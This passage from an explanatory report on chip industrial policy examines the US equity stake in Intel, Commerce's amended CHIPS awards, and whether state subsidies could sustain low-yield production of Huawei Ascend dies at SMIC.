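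The government paid Intel the remaining $5.695 billion and received 274.6 million shares, with more in escrow and an option to buy others. It will benefit as a shareholder if Intel's yields rise. But its shares come with no board seat and no right to information, according to Intel's description in CRN's *Intel’s US Equity Deal*. The government therefore took on more of the financial risk of a poor yield while giving up reporting rights that could have helped it detect one. The filing doesn't give yield as a reason for the change.

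Commerce has since reconsidered other awards. GAO's *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (2026) found in August that Commerce had amended awards for 14 companies and had begun to set the size of new awards partly by considering whether companies would offer equity. The amendments covered milestones, equity and profit sharing, among other terms, according to Manufacturing Dive.

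### Can a subsidy keep a low-yield factory running?

A private company would normally stop making a chip that lost money on every wafer, but a government can pay it to continue. In the earlier example, a factory with a 20 percent yield would get 16 good dies from each $10,000 wafer and sell them for $4,800 in total. At 20,000 wafers a month, the factory would make 3.8 million good dies a year, and covering its loss would cost the government about $1.25 billion. A government that couldn't buy the chips elsewhere might consider the subsidy worthwhile.

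China appears to treat advanced chips this way. Beijing has reportedly rationed SMIC's capacity to favour Huawei, SiEn and Pensun reportedly bought more machines than their customers required, and CXMT decided to make HBM3E despite its low yield.

These reports show that Chinese companies will invest and produce in conditions that might deter an ordinary manufacturer. They don't show that the state is covering losses on Ascend dies. Huawei may not need that help, because the silicon is probably only a small part of a 910C's price even at a 20 percent yield. SMIC also made a net profit in the third quarter of 2026, so it could use earnings from ordinary chips to support a less profitable product.

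Analysts therefore shouldn't assume that SMIC will stop making Ascend dies below some break-even yield. But a subsidy can't make defective dies work. A factory with a 20 percent yield would need to process 80,000 wafers a month to match the 15.4 million good dies that the factory with the 80 percent yield gets from processing 20,000 a month. It would need roughly four times as many machines, and export controls make some of those hard for China to buy at any price.

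Beijing could order SMIC to make more Ascend dies on its existing machines, but Huawei would then have fewer phones to sell, and it couldn't use the extra dies without enough memory.
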